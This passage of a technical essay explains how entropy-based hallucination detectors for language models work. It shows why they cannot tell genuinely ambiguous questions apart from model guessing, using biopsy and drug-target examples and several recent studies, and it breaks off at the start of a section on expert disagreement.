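# Telling genuine ambiguity from model confabulation in uncertainty-based hallucination detectors

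## What do entropy-based detectors measure?

Large language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Entropy-based detectors catch some of these errors, which are called hallucinations. A detector asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes a number called entropy from the sizes of the groups. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they vary more in meaning. Developers treat a high value as a warning that the model may be making up its answer. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no reference work or labelled examples of past errors. But answers can also vary because competent people would answer the question differently.

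Suppose a user asks a model two questions, ten times each. The first is how to classify a biopsy image on which pathologists disagree, and the model answers atypical five times, cancerous three times and benign twice. The second is which single protein a drug targets. The model does not know, and it names one protein five times, another three times and a third twice. Both sets of answers have an entropy of 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), although good pathologists might defend any of the three biopsy readings and the protein names are guesses.

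### From ten answers to one number

The score in both cases is semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's answers after a program groups those with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it to keep differences in wording from adding to the entropy. If a model answers "Paris" 50 percent of the time, "It's Paris" 40 percent and "London" 10 percent, it produces three strings but only two meanings. The entropy is 0.94 nats over strings and 0.33 nats over meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, refined the procedure.

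A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a token (a word or a piece of one) from a probability distribution, so a new random seed can yield a new answer. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, which allows variety, and compute the entropy from them. They draw one more at a temperature of 0.1, which favours the most likely tokens, and treat it as the model's best attempt. They grade accuracy on this answer alone, so the entropy describes the question rather than the particular answer being graded.

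The program then groups answers that entail each other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match when the question asks for the capital of France. A second language model judges entailment. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if it finds no match. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand for the 2023 paper and found that their entailment model was right in 92.7 percent of cases on one dataset and 95.5 percent on another.

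The remaining mistakes can make the program report uncertainty where there is hardly any. In one of the 2024 examples, it separated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from answers that dated it to 1 October 1998. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) traces a class of such failures to nested answers. For example, "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the reverse, so the two-way test separates them.

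The entropy itself is a sum over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(C | x) ln P(C | x)

Here x is the question, C runs over the groups, and P(C | x) is the probability that an answer falls in group C. In the standard version this probability comes from the model's own token probabilities. The program averages the log-probabilities over the length of each answer, adds up the resulting probabilities within each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. Discrete semantic entropy ignores the model's probabilities and simply uses the share of samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues needed the discrete version for GPT-4, which did not expose its token probabilities when they ran their experiments, and found that it performed about as well as the standard one where they could compare them. For the biopsy and the drug it gives:

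| Biopsy answer | Drug answer | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | Protein A | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| Cancerous | Protein B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Benign | Protein C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | | 10 | 1.0 | 1.030 |

With ten samples, the discrete score ranges from 0, when all the answers share one meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33. The maximum is the same whatever the ten differing answers are, and *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) criticises the discrete version for producing constant values of this kind.

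The sum does not depend on what the groups contain. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models whose answers form the same number of groups with the same probabilities. One model's answers have little in common, while the other's are close in meaning without being equivalent. Semantic entropy is the same for both. The paper's own measure replaces the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity, so it assigns less uncertainty to the model whose answers are close in meaning. That helps with near-synonyms but would probably do little for the biopsy, where "benign" and "cancerous" are nearly opposite in meaning.

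Ten samples may also be too few to capture all the meanings a model could produce. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the discrete score with the standard score from 100 samples. They found that the discrete score is too low at the usual sample sizes because the samples miss rare answers. Under a simple model of answer frequencies, they expect ten samples to miss at least one meaning if the model has more than four. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and one of their corrections raises the score for groups of five, three and two from 1.03 to 1.08. This correction raises the score equally for the biopsy and the drug, so a better estimate of the entropy doesn't make the two cases easier to tell apart.

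Acting on the score requires a threshold, and Farquhar and colleagues don't set a universal one. They rank the questions by entropy, let the model decline the most uncertain share, and report its accuracy on the rest for every possible cut-off. Because the biopsy and the drug have the same score, any threshold treats them alike. A clinic that set its threshold at 1.0 nats would flag both, and one that set it at 1.1 would pass both.

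### Wrong and arbitrary

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only those hallucinations they call confabulations, which they define as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". Arbitrary means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D, although the instructions are identical. (The two names stand for different mutations of one protein.) The example stretches the definition slightly, since the model is sometimes right, if only by luck. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, turns the definition into a test, which is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

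The definition excludes several other kinds of error. A model may repeat a common misconception from its training data, mislead in pursuit of a reward, or reason badly in a systematic way. Farquhar and colleagues hold that these failures have different causes and need different remedies. Many are stable errors, wrong answers that a model repeats consistently, so entropy stays low. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero and look perfectly reliable.

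*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Mean entropy was higher for wrong answers (0.115) than for right ones (0.060), as expected, but the difference was too small to be of much use. The detector scored 0.58 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is chance. Stable errors like these are also a practical problem in medicine.

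The word confabulation has since acquired a second meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for confident errors that persist through every rephrasing and resampling, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors that some way of re-asking corrects. This nearly reverses the 2024 study's usage, though a model that confidently gives a different wrong answer each time confabulates in both senses. In tests on two mid-sized open models, Kim and colleagues classified 36 percent of the wrong answers as confabulations and 62 percent as semantic illusions. The 2024 sense is the one that fits entropy detectors, since only errors that vary can raise the entropy.

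### The 2024 result

The usual metric for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, meaning that in about four out of five random pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one had the higher entropy. The average was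 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states.

They also took 150 factual claims from biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-documented people. They checked the claims themselves and found 45 false. The discrete version again had a higher AUROC than the alternatives, in which GPT-4 judged the claims itself.

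These models are now several generations old, so the figures are best read as history. They did show that a good part of the errors models made at the time varied between samples. Farquhar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations, because the wrong answers in the test also included stable errors, which the method was not meant to find. That is fair for the benchmarks, where every dataset had reference answers and GPT-4 marked the sentence-length answers against them. A biopsy on which pathologists disagree has no reference answer, so the 0.790 doesn't show how the score behaves in such cases.

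### What the detector tests and what its user infers

A confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, but the detector tests only for arbitrariness. It compares the model's answers only with one another, not with an outside source such as a drug's label or a pathologist's report. The user infers that an answer is wrong from the variation among the answers.

The inference is well supported when a question has exactly one right answer. At most one group can be right, so the share of correct samples cannot exceed the largest group's share. In the 5–3–2 split on the drug's target, at least five of the ten answers must be wrong. The 2023 data are consistent with this. Kuhn and colleagues counted an average of 3.89 distinct meanings among ten samples on trivia questions that the model got wrong, and 1.89 on questions that it got right. This limit does not apply to the biopsy question, because if all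 three readings are defensible, the ten samples may contain no errors.

A small real case shows the same thing. The chemist Joshua Schrier rebuilt the discrete method on his blog, jschrier, and asked GPT-4o ten times who makes the best pizza on Arthur Avenue in the Bronx. The answers fell into nine groups, with an entropy of 2.16 nats, close to the maximum. Part of that entropy is a grouping error, because some groups named the same restaurant in different words, but sorting by restaurant alone still leaves seven groups and 1.83 nats. Schrier notes that all the restaurants exist. The answers differ on which is best, and people disagree about that too. When he asked which university is closest to the street, all ten answers named Fordham and the entropy was zero.

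*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect using 539 questions in three matched versions. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a key piece of context, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification. The study graded each uncertainty method on how well it ranked answers by quality, with 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions, 0.429 on those with several valid answers, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer questions and questions that lacked context. The scores of all 16 methods in the study fell in the same way, and Tomov and colleagues (2026) have given a theoretical account of why such scores can fall almost to chance level.

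However, the errors went in opposite directions. Uncertainty scores rose when a question had several valid answers but fell when context was missing, presumably because a model that fails to detect the gap answers the same reading of the question each time. An ambiguous question can therefore either trigger an entropy detector or go undetected. None of these were questions on which experts disagree. A question with two acceptable answers still has a complete answer key, unlike the biopsy case.

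### What the designers said about ambiguity

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the detector they designed: "We do not distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in our analysis." Roughly, aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. They add that methods that separate the two would extend their approach. Elsewhere in the article, they attribute the errors they detect to the model's lack of knowledge, but a score that combines both kinds of uncertainty can't establish that cause.

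Nikitin and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, also "do not attempt to disambiguate" the two kinds of uncertainty, reasoning that both contribute to model errors. That position is reasonable on a benchmark with an answer key, but weaker for the biopsy, where variation need not involve an error. Kuhn and colleagues had given a more practical reason in the 2023 paper. Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is hard to estimate for very large models, and they wanted a method that worked on existing models without modification.

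The same three researchers had already treated ambiguous questions as a separate problem in *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022). CLAM handles questions such as "When did he land on the moon?", where the user has a particular astronaut in mind but forgets to name him. It shows a language model a few examples of clear and ambiguous questions and has it classify the new one. If the model classifies the question as ambiguous, CLAM asks the user to clarify and answers only after the reply. The classification depends on the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" after "This question is ambiguous:", and does not use entropy. The researchers found that models of the time could recognise many ambiguous questions but rarely asked about them unprompted.

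### Uncertainty in the case and in the model

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with two examples. Before a coin toss, even the best model can offer only probabilities, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle it, so that uncertainty is epistemic.

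For a language model, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the true distribution of answers, which remains even for a perfect model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. If pathologists divide 5–3–2 over the biopsy, a model that has learned their judgement perfectly reproduces that split, and its 1.03 nats of entropy are entirely aleatoric. The drug has only one target, so the true distribution for that question has no spread, and the model's 1.03 nats are entirely epistemic. Real cases often mix the two.

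The meanings of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" vary across papers. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that researchers use each term for several incompatible mathematical quantities, and argues that two concepts are too few for everything they want to measure. Papers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. According to *Semantic Energy*, it reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, by which the paper means randomness in how the model generates text. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* treats the same score as a tool for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

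Aleatoric uncertainty is usually described as "irreducible", a term that also needs care. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate two classes of objects that overlap when only one feature of each object is known but separate cleanly when a further feature is available. According to *JUCAL* (2026), more examples of the same kind do not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring something new about each case can. For example, a pathologist might order another stain.

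A case is genuinely ambiguous when competent people with the same information give different defensible answers. Its ambiguity is resolvable when a clearer question or more information about the case would remove it. The ambiguity about the nameless astronaut is resolvable by giving the astronaut's name. The biopsy is genuinely ambiguous for pathologists who have only the image, and its ambiguity may also be resolvable if another stain would lead them to agree. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) builds a similar distinction into a system for collecting human judgements. The system gathers more context when a case is ambiguous, and has people deliberate and write new guidelines when they disagree.

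Researchers can test whether experts disagree on a case, and they commonly measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers agree on 80 of 100 slides, and chance alone would have them agree on 50. They agree on 30 more slides than chance predicts, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 30/50, or 0.6. If both readers call 90 percent of slides benign, however, chance alone would have them agree on 82, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of about −0.11.

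## Why can an ambiguous case and a fabrication get the same score?

The biopsy and the drug get the same score because entropy depends only on the model's answers, and the two cases differ in which answers are right. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that entropy tracks a model's error when every question has one right answer, but that this guarantee disappears when questions may have several. They also tested common detectors on questions with several right answers and found many of them little better than chance. The proof is short and hard to fault. The size of the drop in performance is more open to dispute, because it depends on what counts as an error when several answers are right.

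### Splitting the loss

The model's answers to a question form a distribution, p, which a detector estimates by sampling. Tomov and colleagues compare p with a reference distribution, p*, which gives each acceptable answer its correct probability. If ten pathologists split 5–3–2 among three diagnoses for the biopsy, p* is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The drug has only one target protein, so p* gives that protein a probability of 1.

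Cross-entropy measures how badly p predicts answers drawn from p*:

CE(p*, p) = −Σ p*(y) ln p(y)

Here y runs over the possible answers. Each answer costs the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer, so an answer at 0.5 costs 0.69 nats and one at 0.01 costs 4.61. Cross-entropy is the average cost. Adding and subtracting Σ p*(y) ln p*(y) splits it in two:

CE(p*, p) = −Σ p*(y) ln p*(y) + Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) / p(y)] = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

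H(p*) is the entropy of the reference distribution. Even a perfect model would pay this cost, so it is the aleatoric uncertainty. KL(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of using p when the truth is p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as this term and total uncertainty as the sum. Semantic entropy is H(p), which is none of the three:

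| Nats | Biopsy | Drug, if protein A is right | Drug, if protein C is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, H(p) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Aleatoric, H(p*) | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Epistemic, KL(p* ‖ p) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Total, CE(p*, p) | 1.03 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Semantic entropy matches the total on average if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives half the time are right half the time, and so on. For the drug, the expected log loss is then 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) derives the general rule that, in next-token prediction, a calibrated model's mean entropy equals the aleatoric plus the epistemic part. So even when the model is calibrated, entropy estimates only the sum of the two parts, not how much each contributes.

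The KL term is better described as an error than as an uncertainty. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has no spread in its answers but a very large KL. Only someone who already had p* could compute the term. Tomov and colleagues include every mismatch between p and p* in it, whatever the cause, because they assume that a better model could in principle remove the mismatch.

### When there is one right answer

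If p* puts all its weight on a single answer, H(p*) is zero and the KL term equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. High entropy then guarantees a sizeable error, because a widely spread distribution cannot give much probability to any answer, including the right one.

To get a number, find α, the largest probability that any answer can have at a given entropy δ. With K possible answers, α solves

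−α ln α − (1 − α) ln [(1 − α) / (K − 1)] = δ

The left side is the entropy when one answer has probability α and the others share the rest equally, which is the highest entropy possible for that α. The error is then at least −ln α. For three possible answers and an entropy of 1.03, α is about 0.51, so the error is at least 0.67 nats whichever answer is right. This guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With ten, the same entropy allows the leading answer to have a probability as high as 0.77, so the error is only guaranteed to be at least 0.26 nats.

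Low entropy guarantees less. A model that answers one way nine times out of ten has an entropy of 0.33. If its leading answer is right, its error is 0.11 nats, and if not, at least 2.30. Nothing in p shows which of these holds, so any assurance has to come from the model's record on other questions. A model with a low average loss cannot have made many errors that cost 2.30 nats each. Tomov and colleagues turn this into a bound:

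Pr(low error | low entropy) ≥ 1 − L / [−ln(1 − γ) × Pr(low entropy)]

L is the model's average loss, and γ, here 0.9, is the smallest probability that the leading answer can have under the chosen entropy threshold. Suppose the model has low entropy on 60 percent of questions. If its average loss is 0.2 nats, at least 86 percent of its low-entropy answers are right. At a loss of 0.5 nats, this lower bound drops to 64 percent, and at 1.5 nats it is below zero and guarantees nothing.

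The average must come from questions like those the detector will face. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are likely to produce a high loss and leave room for many stable errors, which is consistent with semantic entropy's near-chance score on that benchmark.

### When there may be several

Both guarantees assume that p* puts all its weight on one answer. Without that assumption, the same p is compatible with both zero error and a large error. The proof starts with any distribution p over K answers.

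1. Let p* equal p. The model has matched the truth exactly, and KL(p* ‖ p) is zero.
2. Now put all of p* on the answer that the model gives least often. KL(p* ‖ p) is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability. The K probabilities sum to one, so the smallest is at most 1/K, and the error is at least ln K.

Because p is the same in both situations, any score computed from p is also the same. Such a score therefore cannot distinguish an error of zero from an error of ln K or more.

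One question in the study asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. The reference distribution is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model whose answers match this distribution has an entropy of 1.09 nats and no error. If it instead splits its answers in the same proportions over three proteins, and the correct one has a probability of 0.29, the entropy is still 1.09 nats but the error is 1.24 nats, slightly above the minimum of ln 3, or 1.10.

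The result applies to every formula whose only input is p, so neither more samples nor a better summary of the groups avoids it. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) makes the same point about a model's predicted labels and calls the problem an "algebraic trap". The proof does not cover methods that also use other information, such as the wording of the question or an outside source.

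It is also a worst-case result, which establishes that both kinds of p* exist but does not show how common each is. Suppose that ambiguous questions always trigger the detector, and that 10 percent of the other questions trigger it because the model does not know the answer. If 50 questions in 1,000 are ambiguous, the detector flags 145, about two thirds of them because of the model's ignorance. If 500 are ambiguous, it flags 550, only 9 percent of them for that reason. A quiz app can therefore keep treating entropy as a warning, while a pathology service that receives mostly difficult cases has much less reason to.

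In an appendix, Tomov and colleagues add that the problem is not knowing how much ambiguity there is, rather than ambiguity itself. If a user knew that three answers were equally good, they could calculate the error directly from p, and the usual reading of entropy would be reversed. A model that split its answers evenly would have no error, while one that split them 98–1–1 would have an error of 1.98 nats.

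### Why several models do not solve it

A standard remedy in machine learning is to ask several models, called an ensemble, and treat their disagreement as the sign of ignorance. The idea is that models which have learned about a fair coin will each be unsure of the next toss but will agree on the odds, whereas models that are guessing will guess differently. The usual measure is mutual information:

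MI = H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the models

Here p̄ is the average of the models' distributions. Subtracting each model's own entropy is supposed to remove the ambiguity. If three models all split 5–3–2 across the answers in the same order, mutual information is zero. If each model is certain of a different answer, mutual information reaches its maximum of ln 3.

Mutual information is never larger than H(p̄), because entropy cannot be negative. High mutual information therefore means that p̄ has high entropy, and when there is one right answer, the earlier argument guarantees that p̄ has a large error. That guarantee fails when there are several right answers. For example, if three models are each certain of a different reading of the biopsy, and pathologists divide evenly among those three readings, mutual information is at its maximum, but the average of the models exactly matches the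 split among pathologists.

However, that example concerns the average of the models. Each model alone gives no probability to two of the three readings, so its error is unlimited, and the disagreement is a fair warning to anyone using only one of them.

Low mutual information can also mislead. Three models that learned from much the same text may all split 5–3–2 over the drug's target, so their mutual information is zero even though their error could be as high as 1.61 nats. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* therefore divides a model's reducible loss into a part that an ensemble can access and a part that it can't.

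*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) suggests where ensembles do help. It pooled several datasets and looked at the 5 percent of questions on which a model's own answers varied least. On these questions, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The gap narrowed as the model's answers became more varied. An ensemble can therefore catch some errors that a model repeats consistently, but it adds less when the model's answers vary more, as in the biopsy and drug examples.

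### A test on questions with several answers

Testing the theory requires a p* for each question, but ordinary benchmarks provide only an answer key, so Tomov and colleagues built reference distributions for two existing datasets. One, *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), contains questions that call for several answers however they are phrased. The other, the older AmbigQA, contains real search queries with more than one plausible answer, often because the query can be read in more than one way.

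A language model first rewrote each question to ask for one answer, so that "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" It also picked out a keyword. The researchers then searched about 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and an acceptable answer. Because the two can appear together by accident, a second language model checked that each passage stated the fact in question. For example, a passage that mentions Steve Jobs as chief executive of Apple does not count towards the claim that he founded it.

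Each answer's probability in p* is its share of the supporting passages. For a question about the fire triangle, 31 passages supported heat, 32 supported fuel and 25 supported oxygen. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, 188 supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The researchers dropped questions with an answer that Wikipedia never supported, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA in new sets named MAQA* and AmbigQA*. The average entropy of p* is 1.11 nats in MAQA* and 0.64 in AmbigQA*.

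They tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B (the numbers give the size in billions of parameters). Each came in a base version, which only continues text, and a version tuned to follow instructions. The researchers drew 30 answers per question to estimate p, and used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as the case with one right answer. The measure of success was concordance, the probability that of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger KL error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored as follows:

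| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, tuned | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Performance also fell for the other methods, which included the probability of the single most likely answer, a score that weights words by relevance, and a method that checks whether a model changes its answer after someone suggests another. Mutual information across the three models dropped furthest, from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.50 on MAQA*. Probes, which are small predictors trained on a model's internal activations, reached at most 0.65 on MAQA*. The proof does not cover probes, since activations may contain more information than p does. The probes also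 had only a few hundred questions to train on.

Tomov and colleagues describe performance on ambiguous questions as near random, which is fair for MAQA* but too harsh for AmbigQA*, where many questions have a p* close to a single answer. When they sorted the questions by the entropy of p*, performance fell steadily as ambiguity rose. On the most ambiguous questions, several methods did worse than chance, so a higher score went with a smaller error. The example of three equally good answers predicts this reversal, because when the truth is spread across several answers, a model that varies its answers is closer to it than a model that always gives the same one.

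The problem was worse in larger models. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's performance rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. The researchers' explanation is that a small model often knows none of the correct answers and guesses widely, so its entropy does reflect ignorance, while a larger model varies its answers because it knows several correct ones.

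Instruction tuning also led models to give a single answer to most questions, including ambiguous ones, so their entropy was near zero and their average KL error was higher than that of the base models. A detector applied to a tuned model may therefore miss ambiguity altogether.

### Are corpus counts a fair reference?

Tomov and colleagues argue that p* should come from the training data, because a model that learned from unlimited data would converge on its distribution. They use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. They cite evidence that models' answer probabilities correlate with counts from such text, and they found that the models' KL error was smaller on questions with more supporting passages.

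They also repeated the counting on other collections of text and got distributions close to those from Wikipedia. On a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for completely different ones, the average difference between Wikipedia and RedPajama, a large open training set, was 0.05 for MAQA* and 0.07 for AmbigQA*.

Agreement between corpora makes the counts reliable, but they may still be the wrong thing to measure. Passages about Elsa outnumber passages about Anna two to one, but that doesn't make Elsa the better answer when someone asks for one princess. It also isn't obvious that a good model should say "fuel" slightly more often than "heat". In medicine, the mismatch between how often an answer appears and how good it is could do real harm, since decades of text may support an outdated treatment. The researchers also note that nobody has shown that language models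 would approach these counts with unlimited data.

*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* instead defines p* as the distribution of labels from infinitely many competent annotators, which panels of experts can approximate. This definition is closer to what "genuinely ambiguous" means for the biopsy. But competent people would not disagree about most of MAQA*. For example, everyone accepts that fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen. The proof holds for any p*, but the experimental scores depend on the one used.

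The counts used to estimate p* may also be noisy. Tomov and colleagues allowed for this by treating p* as uncertain, with more uncertainty where there were fewer passages. When they assumed the most uncertainty, semantic entropy's performance for Gemma 3 12B fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA*. They take this as support for their findings, but noise in p* would also pull a good detector's result towards 0.5. TriviaQA has no comparable noise because its p* comes straight from an answer key, so noise may explain some of the drop in performance between TriviaQA and the ambiguous questions.

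TriviaQA has its own flaw as a baseline. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) estimate in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that about 16 percent of its questions are ambiguous. This probably inflates the detectors' scores. If a question has two good answers and the answer key lists only one, a model that alternates between them has high entropy and, by the key, a large error. The detector then gets credit for predicting an error that the model did not make.

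### Questions with known probabilities

For coins and dice, p* doesn't have to be estimated, because the probabilities are known exactly. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", then repeated them with words like "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. They took five samples of each version and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

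Every answer was a valid outcome, but the probabilities were far from the true ones, even though both models could state the correct odds in words. For a coin flip, both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of at least 0.998. For a die roll, both answered four every time. GPT-4.1 gave four a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die, while the true value is 0.17. When told to draw a card at random, the DeepSeek model gave the seven of hearts a probability of 0.994.

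A model that gives heads a probability of 0.999 and tails 0.001 has almost no entropy but a KL error of about 2.8 nats. So low entropy can accompany a large error when the true distribution is spread out, and this conclusion does not depend on Wikipedia. However, the study is small and did not test any detectors, so it cannot show how often the reversal happens on factual questions. The even odds are also an assumption for some prompts, since someone who says "Pick a Shakespeare play" may not want all the plays to be equally likely.

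### Wrong answers or wrong proportions

The *Frozen* question shows why the choice of error measure matters. A model that answers "Elsa" every time is always right, but its KL error against (0.67, 0.33) is about 0.89 nats. That figure depends on a convention, because the logarithm is undefined for an answer that never appears in the samples. Tomov and colleagues assign such answers a probability of 0.01. With 0.001, the error would be about 1.65 nats.

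*Why Don't You Know?* graded answers simply as right or wrong, and it included the same three tuned models. Its questions with several valid answers also came from MAQA and also asked for one answer, although the two sets are not identical. The scores for semantic entropy are far apart:

| Tuned model | Ranking by KL error (Tomov and colleagues) | Ranking right and wrong answers (*Why Don't You Know?*) |
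|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Much of the collapse on MAQA* therefore seems to come from requiring the detector to find wrong proportions as well as wrong answers. That requirement is strange for a trivia question but makes more sense for the biopsy, where a model that always answers "benign" gives a defensible reading but hides that half of the pathologists would call the tissue atypical and others cancerous.

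Even with simple right-or-wrong grading, the detectors do worse on stronger models when questions have several valid answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.85 on questions with one right answer to 0.65 on matched questions with several. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 0.73 to 0.62. For the small Llama model, it stayed at about 0.81. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests this may be because a small model knows only one valid answer and repeats it, while a large one knows several and alternates between them.

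A model that splits its answers equally among N valid ones has an entropy of ln N, so with four valid answers it scores 1.39 nats, well above the score for the guesses about the drug. GPT-4.1 was right on 92 percent of these questions, so a threshold that flagged the varied answers would mostly have flagged correct ones. The newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same kind of decline in a limited check.

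Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a similar pattern with other data. On unambiguous questions, the error rate rose with semantic entropy, while on ambiguous ones it was about the same at low and high entropy. One example asks how many levels Pac-Man has. Either 256 (the total) or 21 (the level after which the game stops getting harder) is acceptable. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy put the chance of a mistake at 74 percent.

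### Why an earlier study found entropy more robust

Yang and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in the original MAQA study, reporting that entropy, and especially consistency between repeated responses, remained useful on questions with several answers. On factual questions, the average AUROC for consistency was 0.81 with one right answer and 0.79 with several. The AUROC for entropy fell further, from 0.75 to 0.68, but stayed well above chance.

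The difference lies mainly in the prompt. Yang and colleagues told the model that the question had several answers and asked it to list them all. One of their 2,042 questions is about the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, and the correct response is a list of three names. A model that has learned the names will give the same three every time, while a model that hasn't will produce varying lists. Because only one full list is correct, p* over complete lists has almost no spread, which is the condition under which the guarantees hold. When asked for just one judge, a model that has learned all three names can answer differently each time.

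They also calculated entropy differently, from the spread of the model's probabilities at the first token of each list item, without sampling whole answers and grouping them by meaning. As the number of correct answers grew, the probability of the most likely token fell, although the top five tokens together kept about the same share. Yang and colleagues infer that models internally rank valid answers, which keeps the probabilities concentrated. Consistent with this, asking one model to start with the most likely and common answers raised the AUROC of entropy from 0.60 to 0.79 on questions with very long lists.

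The same change of prompt would also change the result in the biopsy case. If a model has learned the pathologists' views and is asked for a single reading, its answers will vary between atypical, cancerous and benign. It should list all three each time if asked for every reading a competent pathologist might defend, so the entropy over its lists would be close to zero.

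## When experts disagree, is the case ambiguous?

Disagreement among experts is good evidence that a case is hard to classify, but weaker evidence that it is genuinely ambiguous. When ten pathologists split 5–3–2 among three diagnoses for a biopsy, all three may be defensible. But experts also disagree because they lack information, understand the categories differently or make mistakes. Data on breast biopsies, psychiatric diagnoses and graded chatbot replies suggest that these other causes are common, although few studies can separate them cleanly.

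### Five sources of a split

At least five things could divide the ten pathologists, and a further check would turn out differently for each:

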